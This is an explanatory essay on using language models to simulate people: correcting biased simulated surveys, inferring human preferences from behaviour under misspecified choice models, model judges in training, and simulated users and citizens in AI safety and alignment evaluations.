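A pollster can also leave the model as it is and correct its results. Suppose a large simulated sample shows 70% support for a proposal. The pollster then surveys a small random sample of real people and simulates the same people. Of the real people, 55% support the proposal, compared with 68% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation is 13 points too high in this group, so the pollster subtracts 13 points from the large simulation:

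corrected estimate = S_large + (H_small − S_small) = 70% + (55% − 68%) = 57%

S_large and S_small are simulated support in the large and small samples, and H_small is human support in the small one. If both samples come from the same population and the same model simulates everyone the same way, the two simulated averages contain the same bias. The bias cancels, so the estimate equals true support on average, however bad the simulation is.

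The same formula can be written as 55% + (70% − 68%). This version makes it clear that the human survey does most of the work. The simulation adds only 2 points, because the model expects the people in the small sample to be slightly less supportive than the population. If the model is poor at telling people apart, the pollster should give this adjustment a lower weight, w:

estimate = H_small + w × (S_large − S_small)

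To find the best weight, suppose that simulations are free and the pollster runs an unlimited number, so that S_large has no random error. The variance of the estimate is then

(σ_H² + w²σ_S² − 2wρσ_Hσ_S) / n

Here n is the number of real people, σ_H and σ_S are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and ρ is the correlation between them across people. The variance is smallest when w = ρσ_H/σ_S. Substituting this weight gives

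(1 − ρ²) × σ_H² / n

Without simulations, a survey's estimate has a variance of σ_H²/n. Even unlimited simulations reduce this variance only by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between simulated and human answers. In the mega-study of digital twins, that correlation averaged about 0.20, so unlimited twins would reduce the variance by about 4%, making a survey of 960 people about as precise as one of 1,000 people without twins.

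| Correlation across people | Human sample saved |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 81% |

The savings would be larger than average for some questions. When Peng and colleagues asked people how much they lacked control over their lives, the twins' correlation was 0.555, which would reduce the sample needed by about 31%. But twins based only on demographic facts had an average correlation of 0.145, which would reduce it by about 2%, and pollsters can adjust for demographics without a language model.

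The weight also matters. If the correlation is 0.20 and the standard deviations are equal, the simple version with a weight of 1 has a variance 60% higher than that of the human survey alone. The pollster in the example would do better with a weight of about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 55.4% instead of 57%.

Skipping the human sample is worse, because more simulated respondents can't remove a bias they all share. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer to a question was about as accurate as the average of 10 real people, and adding more twins wouldn't have changed that.

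### Situations nobody has measured

The correction requires data from people who have already faced the situation. If a government is considering a new kind of tax, or a company has an app that nobody has used, H_small doesn't exist. The pollster could use the error measured on a similar question, but this is risky. The twins overstated the default effect for organ donation and missed it for electricity, so applying the first error to the second question would have made the prediction worse.

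Trained models have a similar problem. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a specially built simulator with other methods, measuring error by total variation distance. On new questions from surveys like those in its training data, the simulator had an error of 0.045, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model based on demographics. On entirely new questions, the simulator had an error of 0.047, while Claude Opus 5.5, with a few examples in the prompt, had an error of 0.033. General models may therefore be the better choice in unfamiliar situations, but nobody can check how wrong they are in a particular situation without human data.

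Human data also correct only what the researchers measured. If the 55% in the example is the share of people who say they will cook on Wednesday, the result is a better estimate of what people say. To estimate how many will cook, researchers have to check whether a sample of them cooked that night. Even then, the correction improves only the estimate of the average, not the prediction of whether a particular tired cook will order pizza.

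## What goes wrong when an AI infers wants from choices?

An AI that helps someone has to work out what they want, often with little evidence except what they do. But a person who orders pizza may have wanted pizza, or may have wanted vegetables and been too tired to chop them. To infer wants from behaviour, the AI needs a theory of how wants produce behaviour. If that theory assumes people deliberate more than they do, the AI will mistake habits for preferences.

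A mistake about what someone wants is harder to notice than a wrong prediction about what they will do. If a model predicts that the cook will make dinner on Wednesday, anyone can check that night, but they can't check what the cook wanted in the same way.

Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse version starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong reward function may do no harm if the aim is only to copy an expert's skill. The error matters much more if the aim is to find out what someone wants.

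### Four evenings on the phone

Most of this research assumes that people choose better options more often, with random errors. This is the noisily rational choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options

The number β is the person's assumed reliability. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

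Suppose someone scrolls on their phone on four evenings and reads a book on the fifth. Either they value scrolling one unit more than reading, or they value reading one unit more, and at the start both are equally likely. With β = 3, a person who prefers scrolling will scroll on 95% of evenings, and a person who prefers reading will scroll on 5%. Each evening of scrolling therefore multiplies the odds that they prefer scrolling by e^β, or about 20, and each evening of reading divides the odds by the same amount. After all five evenings the odds are

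e^(4β) / e^β = e^(3β)

The odds in favour of scrolling are e^9, or about 8,100 to 1, with β = 3, and e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, with β = 0.5.

Now suppose the person picks up the phone out of habit, and would scroll on four evenings out of five whichever activity they valued more. The five evenings are then equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. A mixture of habit and choice can even reverse the conclusion:

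| Theory of how the person chooses | Odds that they prefer scrolling |
|---|---|
| Noisily rational, β = 3 | 8,100 to 1 |
| Noisily rational, β = 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Scrolls on 80% of evenings, whatever they value | 1 to 1 |
| Scrolls out of habit on half of evenings, chooses with β = 3 on the rest | 1 to 1.7 |

In the last row, the single evening of reading is stronger evidence of what the person prefers than the four evenings of scrolling. Someone with this habit who preferred reading would still scroll on about half of all evenings, so scrolling is weak evidence that they prefer it. But someone who preferred scrolling would read on only 2% of evenings.

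Choosing a low β to allow for habits only delays the problem, because habits, unlike random errors, don't average out over time. If the person keeps up the same pattern for fifty evenings, the odds for scrolling rise to more than 3 million to 1, even with β = 0.5.

### When no inference is better

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much the wrong theory of how people choose distorts inferences about what they value. They used simulated people because researchers don't know real people's true reward functions and so can't score inferences about them. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some were too optimistic, and others overestimated their control over random events. A program inferred what they valued from their actions.

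When the program treated people with such biases as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had kept its initial guess. The scrolling example shows how this can happen. If the person prefers reading, the program with β = 3 gives that preference a probability of about 1 in 8,100. Its loss, −ln p, is 9.0, compared with 0.69 for a program that stayed at its initial 50%.

But when the program had the correct theory of a person's bias, it often learned more from them than from a perfectly rational person. Chan and colleagues found this for every kind of irrationality they tried except one based on prospect theory, provided the bias was set to a suitable strength. In their driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed, so the program can't learn their taste from the manoeuvre. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and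 stays in lane if they don't. The program also did better than with the noisily rational model when it assumed the right type of bias but only roughly the right strength.

These results are encouraging when a person's biases are already known, as they were in the simulations, where the researchers chose them. With real people, an AI would have to work out the biases and the wants together.

### Explanations that behaviour can't rule out

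Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never separate the two. They describe a person as a pair, a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including all their biases. An observer sees only the actions, and many different pairs produce the same ones. Three of these pairs are absurd but fit any behaviour perfectly:

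| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | They act as they do whatever they want |
| Exactly what they do at each moment | They always pick the best option |
| The opposite of what they do at each moment | They always pick the worst option |

More observation doesn't help. All three explanations still fit even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Without any assumption about the person's rationality, an AI can't even limit the possible harm, because whatever it does, the person could have wants for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

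Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Each absurd pair needs only that program and a few extra lines, so the absurd pairs are among the simplest explanations.

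A sensible pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The behaviour doesn't determine how much of each price is bias, and people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, may judge it differently. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support the claim that the sensible pair is longer, but they don't prove it. The claim also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is very short.

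Another part of the argument holds even if the sensible pair is short. We can reverse both halves of any sensible account of a person, so that they want the opposite of what we thought and plan to get the opposite of what they want. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few lines. This means we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

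Yet people infer each other's wants all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI needs such assumptions too, and can't derive them from behaviour alone.

They suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. Suppose Alice has a very strong poker hand, her opponent Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has concluded from his confidence that he will win. These opposite wants lead to the same action. Someone who could see whether Alice reasoned from the cards or from Bob's confidence could tell which want she had, provided they knew what each part of her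 reasoning referred to, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

The argument doesn't show that a real AI would settle on an absurd explanation. A language model is trained on a great deal of text in which people explain each other's behaviour, so it has probably learned many human assumptions, though these may be wrong.

### Why better prediction doesn't solve it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument without theorems. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, he imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he still considers it wide open.

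Asking the person doesn't solve the problem, because the table already includes how they would answer any question. An answer is one more piece of behaviour, and someone still has to decide how far to trust it.

Christiano argues that accuracy is the wrong target, because a perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate them. To make better decisions for the person than they would make themselves, an AI must know which of their actions were mistakes, so that it can avoid those and copy the rest. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he writes. But the usual way of training a model rewards it for matching what people do, including their mistakes.

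This limits what the corrections in the previous section can achieve. Training on human responses made Centaur and the Kuaishou simulator better at predicting what people do. A model trained the same way on records of evenings at home might correctly predict that this person scrolls on 80% of them, but that accuracy wouldn't show whether they would welcome help to scroll less.

Christiano accepts that the method works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple theory of their errors is good enough. He thinks it probably fails for tasks such as designing a city. He also thinks goal inference is a promising approach to AI safety, partly because researchers can build and test such systems now. He objects to the assumption that a person is a rational agent plus some noise.

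### Richer theories of mistakes

One way to drop that assumption is to describe how mistakes happen. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, modeled an agent that plans only a few steps ahead and can confuse its goal with a similar one or carry out an action it didn't intend.

One experiment used animations of a character who walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one animation, the character uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second. The 18 participants recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though the character could no longer reach it. The noisily rational model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem instead, because that was now the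 only one within reach. The model assumes that the character has planned the whole route, so it cannot represent a goal that someone has accidentally made impossible.

Across all 16 animations, the richer model's inferences correlated with the participants' at 0.87, a better fit than the noisily rational model's. The noisily rational model fit slightly better when the only mistakes were false steps, which random noise describes well. In a second experiment, the character stacked lettered blocks to spell a word and sometimes misspelled it, for example "paer" for "pear". The participants again worked out what the character wanted despite the mistake.

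A maze suits this approach because the observer knows the possible goals in advance and the mistakes come from bad planning. Someone who picks up a phone out of habit hasn't planned at all. A designer could add habits to the model, as in the last row of the scrolling table, but would then have to decide how often habit takes over, and that number determined which activity the person seemed to prefer.

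### How wrong can the theory be?

No theory of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right one is good enough for inferring what people want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports both discouraging and encouraging results on this question.

In the worst case, a tiny error in the program's theory of how a person chooses can make the inferred values wrong by more than half the largest possible error. To prove this, Hong and colleagues altered the person's choice probabilities at exactly the actions the program observed. Real people's biases are unlikely to match the observed actions so closely.

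The good answer needs an assumption called log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues then prove that

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here D measures the average gap between the person's real choice probabilities and the ones the theory predicts, and c is a constant that depends on the choice probabilities. If a better theory reduces D, the limit on the error falls in proportion.

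They also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A program had to infer from their play where the pad was. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers shifted its assumptions about the players from near-perfect play towards how they really played.

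This is reassuring when the error is small, but habits can make it large. In the scrolling example, the theory with β = 3 predicts that someone who prefers reading will scroll on 5% of evenings, but a person with a strong phone habit scrolls on 80%. The limit on the error is then too loose to be very reassuring. The game's goal was also much simpler than a person's values, since all but one number in it was known.

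Skalse and Abate prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a wrong β doesn't affect the order in which the noisily rational model ranks possible courses of action. In the scrolling example, both values of β favoured scrolling, and only the confidence changed. Any other error in the theory can change the ranking. If the program only has to find the best course of action, it is enough that in every situation the person chooses the best option more often than any other. Someone who prefers reading but scrolls on four evenings out of five doesn't meet even this weaker condition.

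Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), is more pessimistic. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate (how much less a person cares about tomorrow than about today) would give nearly correct preferences. They have since proved that this isn't guaranteed, however small the error in the rate.

Suppose a late night gives someone 90 units of pleasure now and takes away 100 tomorrow, and they value tomorrow's pleasure at 0.9 of today's. The late night is then worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0 to them. A late night that gives 90,000 and takes away 100,000 is also worth 0, so their choices can't reveal which of the two it is. A program that uses 0.91 instead of 0.9 calculates a loss of 1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, and the second error could outweigh everything else the person cares about.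 Published estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01, and many psychologists think people don't discount at a constant rate at all.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined and for measuring error by the distance between reward numbers, since doubling every number changes that distance but not what the person prefers. But Skalse and Abate's own measure compares rankings and does not account for how much is at stake. Confusing a slight preference for reading with a slight preference for scrolling can therefore count as the largest possible error, although the person would hardly mind.

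The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that a slightly wrong theory of how people choose doesn't guarantee accurate inferences about their wants, and Hong and colleagues show that such a theory often works in simple tasks. Neither result shows that the noisily rational model is reliable for someone whose most frequent choice isn't the one they value most. Such a person's habits may differ from their wants, though whether a habit counts against a person's real wants is disputed.

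### People make the same inference

Language models don't usually calculate with an explicit formula, but they may infer wants as if they did. Besides looking at predictions about gambles, Liu and colleagues tested this with an experiment that Jern and colleagues had run with people. Participants saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X. Someone who gives up both A and B to get X probably likes X a lot, while someone who takes X when nothing else is offered reveals very little about how much they like it.

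Jern and colleagues found that people's rankings almost exactly matched those of a program that assumes noisily rational choice and applies Bayes' rule, as in the scrolling example. Liu and colleagues gave the models every possible pair of the 47 choices, asked which choice in each pair was stronger evidence, and turned the answers into a ranking. The table shows the correlations for GPT-4o when it reasoned before answering. For the program, the table uses whichever of two versions matched best.

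| Choices between | GPT-4o and people | GPT-4o and program | People and program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Electric shocks | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Choices between shocks are harder to interpret than choices between sweets, because someone who accepts shock A to avoid both B and C may just want fewer shocks, and may not mind A any less than the others. GPT-4o's rankings for the shocks were closer to people's than to the program's, so it may share some human shortcuts as well as the assumption of rationality. Without reasoning, its rankings for the sweets had a correlation of only 0.65 with people's. The smaller and weaker Llama-3-8B reached 0.66 even with reasoning.

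In the gamble experiments, Liu and colleagues compared the models' predictions with what people chose, and found that the same assumption made the predictions worse. In this experiment, they compared the models' inferences with other people's judgements, and the models did very well. The correlation of 0.97 shows that GPT-4o interprets choices as people do, but not that either is right about what the choosers liked.

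Human raters can't expose a model's mistake in treating a habit as a preference if they, too, assume that people mostly do what they value. Suppose a developer pays people to check a model's inferences. A rater sees a record of someone's choices over five evenings and the model's conclusion that the person prefers scrolling. Under that assumption, the conclusion looks sensible, so the rater approves it. Adding more raters doesn't help if they all make the same assumption. If the developer then trains the model on these ratings, the training rewards the assumption, and a model that correctly suspected a habit might score lower.

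The maze experiment shows that this doesn't apply to every mistake. Alanqary and colleagues' participants readily saw that the character had wasted a key, and many raters would suspect a habit in someone who scrolls until two every night. The choices between sweets, by contrast, gave people little reason to suspect a mistake. So raters can catch the errors that people generally recognise in each other.

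Raters are much less likely to catch influences that people don't notice even in themselves. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, didn't realise that the stockings' position had influenced which pair they chose. If a model inferred that the shoppers had a taste for the pair they chose, both the raters and the shoppers would probably approve.

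## Where does alignment work rely on simulated people?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so AI developers often use language models in their place. A model may grade an assistant's answers during training, play the users who talk to the assistant, or stand in for the citizens who decide what rules the assistant should follow. In each case, a wrong prediction about people can lead to flaws in the assistant or in the tests meant to show that it is safe.

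### A model as the judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an assistant writes two answers to a question, and a second model judges which one people would prefer or which one better follows a list of principles. Developers use many such judgements to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They usually assume that

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

This is the noisily rational choice model for two options, with β = 1.

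Training an assistant on these scores can enlarge the judge's errors. Suppose 60% of users would prefer a blunt answer to a polite one, but the judge picks the polite one 80% of the time. Developers take an assistant that gives each answer half the time and train it according to the post-training formula given earlier, with its β set to 0.5. The assistant ends up blunt 69% of the time if the ratings come from users and 6% of the time if they come from the judge, so the judge's error of 40 percentage points grows to 63 points in the assistant's behavior.

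Language models acting as judges do tend to be too lenient, at least in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an airline or an online shop, talked to an AI agent and rated the conversation. GPT-5.1 then rated the same conversations. Its scores were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall quality. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

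Replacing the judge with a fixed rule still gives results that often differ from people's judgments. An automatic check passed a conversation if the shop's or airline's records ended up exactly as expected. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed.

Model judges agree with people better when the questions are narrow. In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, the judge answers up to 35 short questions, mostly yes or no. Its agreement with clinicians was at least 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about the same as the clinicians' agreement with each other. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that an early version of the judge was more lenient than clinicians. These results show that a model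 can apply a clinical checklist, which is easier than predicting how a distressed person would feel about a reply.

There is less evidence on whether models disagree more with some groups of people than with others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' judgements on subjective matters such as politeness agreed more with White annotators than with Black or Asian ones. An assistant trained on such judgements could suit some users better than others, and an average score would not show the difference.

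The leniency has been demonstrated, but its effect on trained assistants is an inference. If the same kind of model both trains and tests an assistant, the test will probably repeat the training error and make the assistant look better than it is. Excess knowledge in simulated people could have a similar effect. The digital twins understood fees much better than the people they represented, and a model judge with that fault might approve an explanation that most customers can't follow.

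### Customers who make it easy

User simulators write the user's side of a conversation with a chatbot. In *Real or Robotic*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave nine models the start of real chats between people and a chatbot and had them write the person's next message. The simulated messages only weakly resembled the real ones on 21 measures of style, wording, grammar and meaning. Twelve people who tried the same task did no better, except on grammar.

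People were clearly better than the models at predicting when someone would stop chatting. Depending on the model, simulated users carried on 87% to 99% of the time, and their predictions of stopping scored worse than random guesses on F1, which penalises models that rarely predict a stop. But the models also predicted stops about equally often whether or not the real person had left. Closing a chat takes as little thought as scrolling past a video, so this looks like the same error as the excess of likes on Kuaishou.

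Newer models have similar problems. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 1,000 real chatbot conversations on subjects from computer hardware to mental health. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user, and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot more.

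Simulated customers make an agent's work easier than people do. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages as a customer, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The participants were paid to play a role and lost nothing if the agent failed, so real customers may be even harder to serve.

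Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They chose 18 shopping tasks by how often an agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, with three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

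Task selection explains part of the first gap. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Agents were probably just unlucky on some of the tasks that looked impossible.

The averages by group are more informative:

| Customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated | 50% |
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% |
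| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |
| The same group, aged 55 and over | 33.4% |

The simulated figure is 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. It happens to be almost exactly right for the first group of people and more than 10 points too high for the second. The last row comes from only 22 people, but a developer who tested only with simulated customers would not have seen that the agent served some people much worse.

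### Do more difficult simulated users help?

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra and colleagues, 2026) tries to make simulated users as awkward as real ones. A program writes instructions for the simulator, such as to leave the order number out of the first message. Another model repeatedly rewrites the program so that the simulated conversations resemble real ones on 19 features, including message length and how often the user pushes back. Starting with instructions to be polite and patient gave similar results, so the awkwardness came from the real conversations rather than the researchers' assumptions.

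Sixteen people then read conversations without knowing who had written the customer's side. They judged 80.4% of the new simulated customers to be human, compared with 80.0% of real people and 46.5% of the default simulated customers. But a customer can seem human without behaving as a particular person would, so a better test is whether training an agent on these simulated customers helps it deal with real people.

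Chopra and colleagues trained one version of an agent on conversations with default simulated customers and another on a mixture that included the new ones. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first version completed 29.5% of tasks and the second 36.4%. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 23% relative improvement. If each version had about half of the chats, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. A comparison within tasks favoured the second version more strongly, giving it about double the odds of success. Unwanted actions, the result closest to safety, fell from 18.6% to 10.2%. Participants were shown a model's suggestions for what to say next, so their behaviour wasn't entirely their own.

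*MIMESIS* (2026) reports more consistent gains. Agents trained with its purpose-built simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, no matter which of nine other models played the user in the test. But no people took part in that comparison, so it shows only that the training carries over from one simulator to others.

In customer service, researchers have shown that simulated users often make an agent look more capable than it is. Simulated users probably also hide some unsafe behaviour, because an agent that never deals with a confused or impatient customer has fewer chances to do the wrong thing.

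### Simulated users in distress

Safety tests need users whom developers can't easily recruit. Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT. They argue that hiring people to play such users would raise ethical questions, cost too much and be impossible to repeat for every new model. Their safety test, VERA-MH, has a model play 100 characters, designed with clinicians, who differ in their suicide risk and in how openly they disclose it. In early versions, these simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then instructed the model to match each character's tone and to leave when the chatbot stopped being useful. After that change, many of the simulated users left in apparent frustration.

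Researchers mostly check such simulations by asking experts whether they seem realistic. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians found VERA-MH's original simulated users mostly realistic, though repetitive. But the users' openness about their risk exactly matched their instructions less than half the time. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test with simulated teenagers, four clinicians assessed ten conversations. Nine people with experience or knowledge of treating addiction rated the simulated patients in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) above the midpoint of the scale for realism. These assessments are useful but limited, because clinicians know how patients talk in a consulting room, and people may write differently to a chatbot.

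Comparisons with people suggest that simulated counselling clients open up too quickly. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) compares them with people recruited online who had talked to the same counselling bot. The basic simulated clients revealed up to 20% of the background facts in their profiles within the first few turns, much more than the real clients did. They disclosed facts more slowly in a version that controlled which ones the model could see. In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026), an older model also disclosed problems sooner and more neatly than people playing clients. Counsellors who practised on simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) wanted the patients to show more resistance and ambivalence.

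A safety score could be too high if simulated users are more open than real ones. Suppose a chatbot responds well to 95% of users who say openly that they are suicidal, and to 60% of those who only hint at it. If 80% of simulated users are open, the chatbot fails 12% of the time in the simulation. If only 30% of real users are open, it fails 29.5% of the time in real use, so the simulation underestimates its failure rate by more than half.

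Real users can be much harder to understand than a persona with a list of symptoms. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours, in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm or suicide and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier didn't react. In all, the audit found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash offered no crisis resources. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and the audit didn't include simulated users for comparison.

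Researchers can also replay real conversations. Earlier tests of whether chatbots encourage delusions relied on simulated conversations, as Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) point out in *DelusionEval*. They instead used transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, and had newer models write the next reply at each point. Anthropic does something similar with conversations about suicide and self-harm that users shared through its feedback button.

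When Moore and colleagues put another 350 earlier messages before the conversation in their replays, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. VERA-MH recommends at most 30 turns and treats each conversation separately, which is a particular problem for testing emotional dependence because it can develop over many sessions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examines the original transcripts, reports that some people devised rituals to carry the memory of "their" chatbot into a new session and check that it was still the same one.

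But replay is also limited, because the person's messages are fixed. If a new model gives a calming answer, the transcript can't show whether the person would have calmed down. Moore and colleagues wanted to compare models in live conversations with real and simulated people, but found the experiment too difficult to design. Their judge also agreed only moderately with human annotators (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement).

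Simulated users can be too mild for tests that need angry ones, and this problem is better documented. Simulated customers on Kuaishou were too polite, and those in the study by Zhou and colleagues made fewer accusations than people did. Testers can prompt a model to act furious, but they still have to guess when a real person would become furious and what would calm them.

Some simulations make chatbots look less safe than they are in ordinary use. In VERA-MH, 90% of the simulated users have some suicide risk, while clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in only 1% of a random sample of Ash conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tests nine chatbots with 30 kinds of vulnerable user and states that these users are not calibrated to real patients. The audit is designed to find failures, so its failure rate doesn't show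 how often they happen in ordinary use.

Researchers have checked parts of these simulations against real conversations, but none of these studies shows whether a chatbot would get the same safety score with real users in crisis. Researchers have also shown that simulated clients can be too forthcoming, and it is plausible to infer that this makes chatbots look safer than they are. In its guidance for such tests, Anthropic asks researchers to check them against real usage where possible.

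### Simulated citizens

A model could also represent people when a group makes a decision, for example about which requests an AI should refuse. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to speak for individuals in a process for finding statements a group can agree on. They judge a representative by whether the outcome is equivalent when the model takes the person's place, and they conclude that training such representatives is feasible. The work goes back to a 2023 workshop, according to the reference list of *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), so current models might do better.

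The main arguments for simulated publics are that they are faster to consult and can include more people. America in One Room took hundreds of people a whole weekend, whereas a model can fill in a questionnaire in seconds. A developer could therefore consult a simulated public about every draft of a rule instead of only the final version. A simulated representative could also take part on behalf of someone who has no free weekend, doesn't speak the language of the meeting or would never answer a pollster. Without simulations, developers would often choose the rules alone, so even an imperfect simulation might alert them to an objection they had missed.

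Whether a simulation's errors matter depends on how the group decides. Suppose 70 of 100 people support a rule that lets an AI report users to the police, and 30 strongly oppose it. A simulation that gives everyone the most common view predicts 100 supporters. Under a majority vote, the real and simulated publics both adopt the rule, so the representatives pass the test. But if the group rejects any rule that more than 20 people strongly oppose, the real public rejects this one while the simulated public still adopts it.

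Under-dispersion would therefore make a rule look more widely accepted than it is, and make an AI that follows the rule look safer than it is. Simulations are most likely to leave out people with unusual combinations of views, who had no close counterpart in the simulated samples that Kumagae and Kaneko tested. But if simulated partisans are too hostile, or simulated negotiators never concede, a developer might instead give up on a compromise that real people would have accepted. These effects on AI rules are inferences from surveys and simulated negotiations.

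Researchers can use a small human sample to correct an average statistically, but not the arguments that one person's representative made in a discussion. People also change their minds when they meet, and the simulations of America in One Room predicted such changes poorly.

Another objection is that people who vote or attend a meeting can change their minds, refuse to take part and hold their representatives to account. If a company predicts their views without asking, they can do none of these things, even when the prediction is right. The objection is weaker if people choose to use an AI representative and can correct what it says, but reading what it says takes up some of the time it saves.

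### Experiments with people

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argued that alignment researchers need to study people as well as machines. One way to align an AI is to ask people many questions about what is better or worse and train the AI on their answers. This would be enough if people answered reliably, but they have biases, lack knowledge and can't think about a question for as long as it deserves.

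Irving and Askell's main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that the most convincing arguments will be true and useful. A judge who gives up a bias once somebody points it out could reach better answers than they would alone, but one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would reward the debater who exploits it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only if judges are good enough, and that only experiments can show whether people are. They proposed starting these experiments at once, with people also playing the debaters because the AI systems of 2019 couldn't argue well enough.

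When Irving and Askell announced the paper, OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists. The studies of user simulators are part of what they called for, since hundreds of people took part in conversations that developers had left to models. But those people acted as customers, not as judges of difficult arguments. Irving and Askell wanted people to stand in for machines, whereas in much other work developers now use machines in place of people.

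A model judge would be especially risky in a test of debate. It may know more than a person and spot false claims that would have fooled them, which would make debate look safer than it is with human judges. It could also fall for tricks that no person would, which would make debate look less safe. Both effects are inferences.

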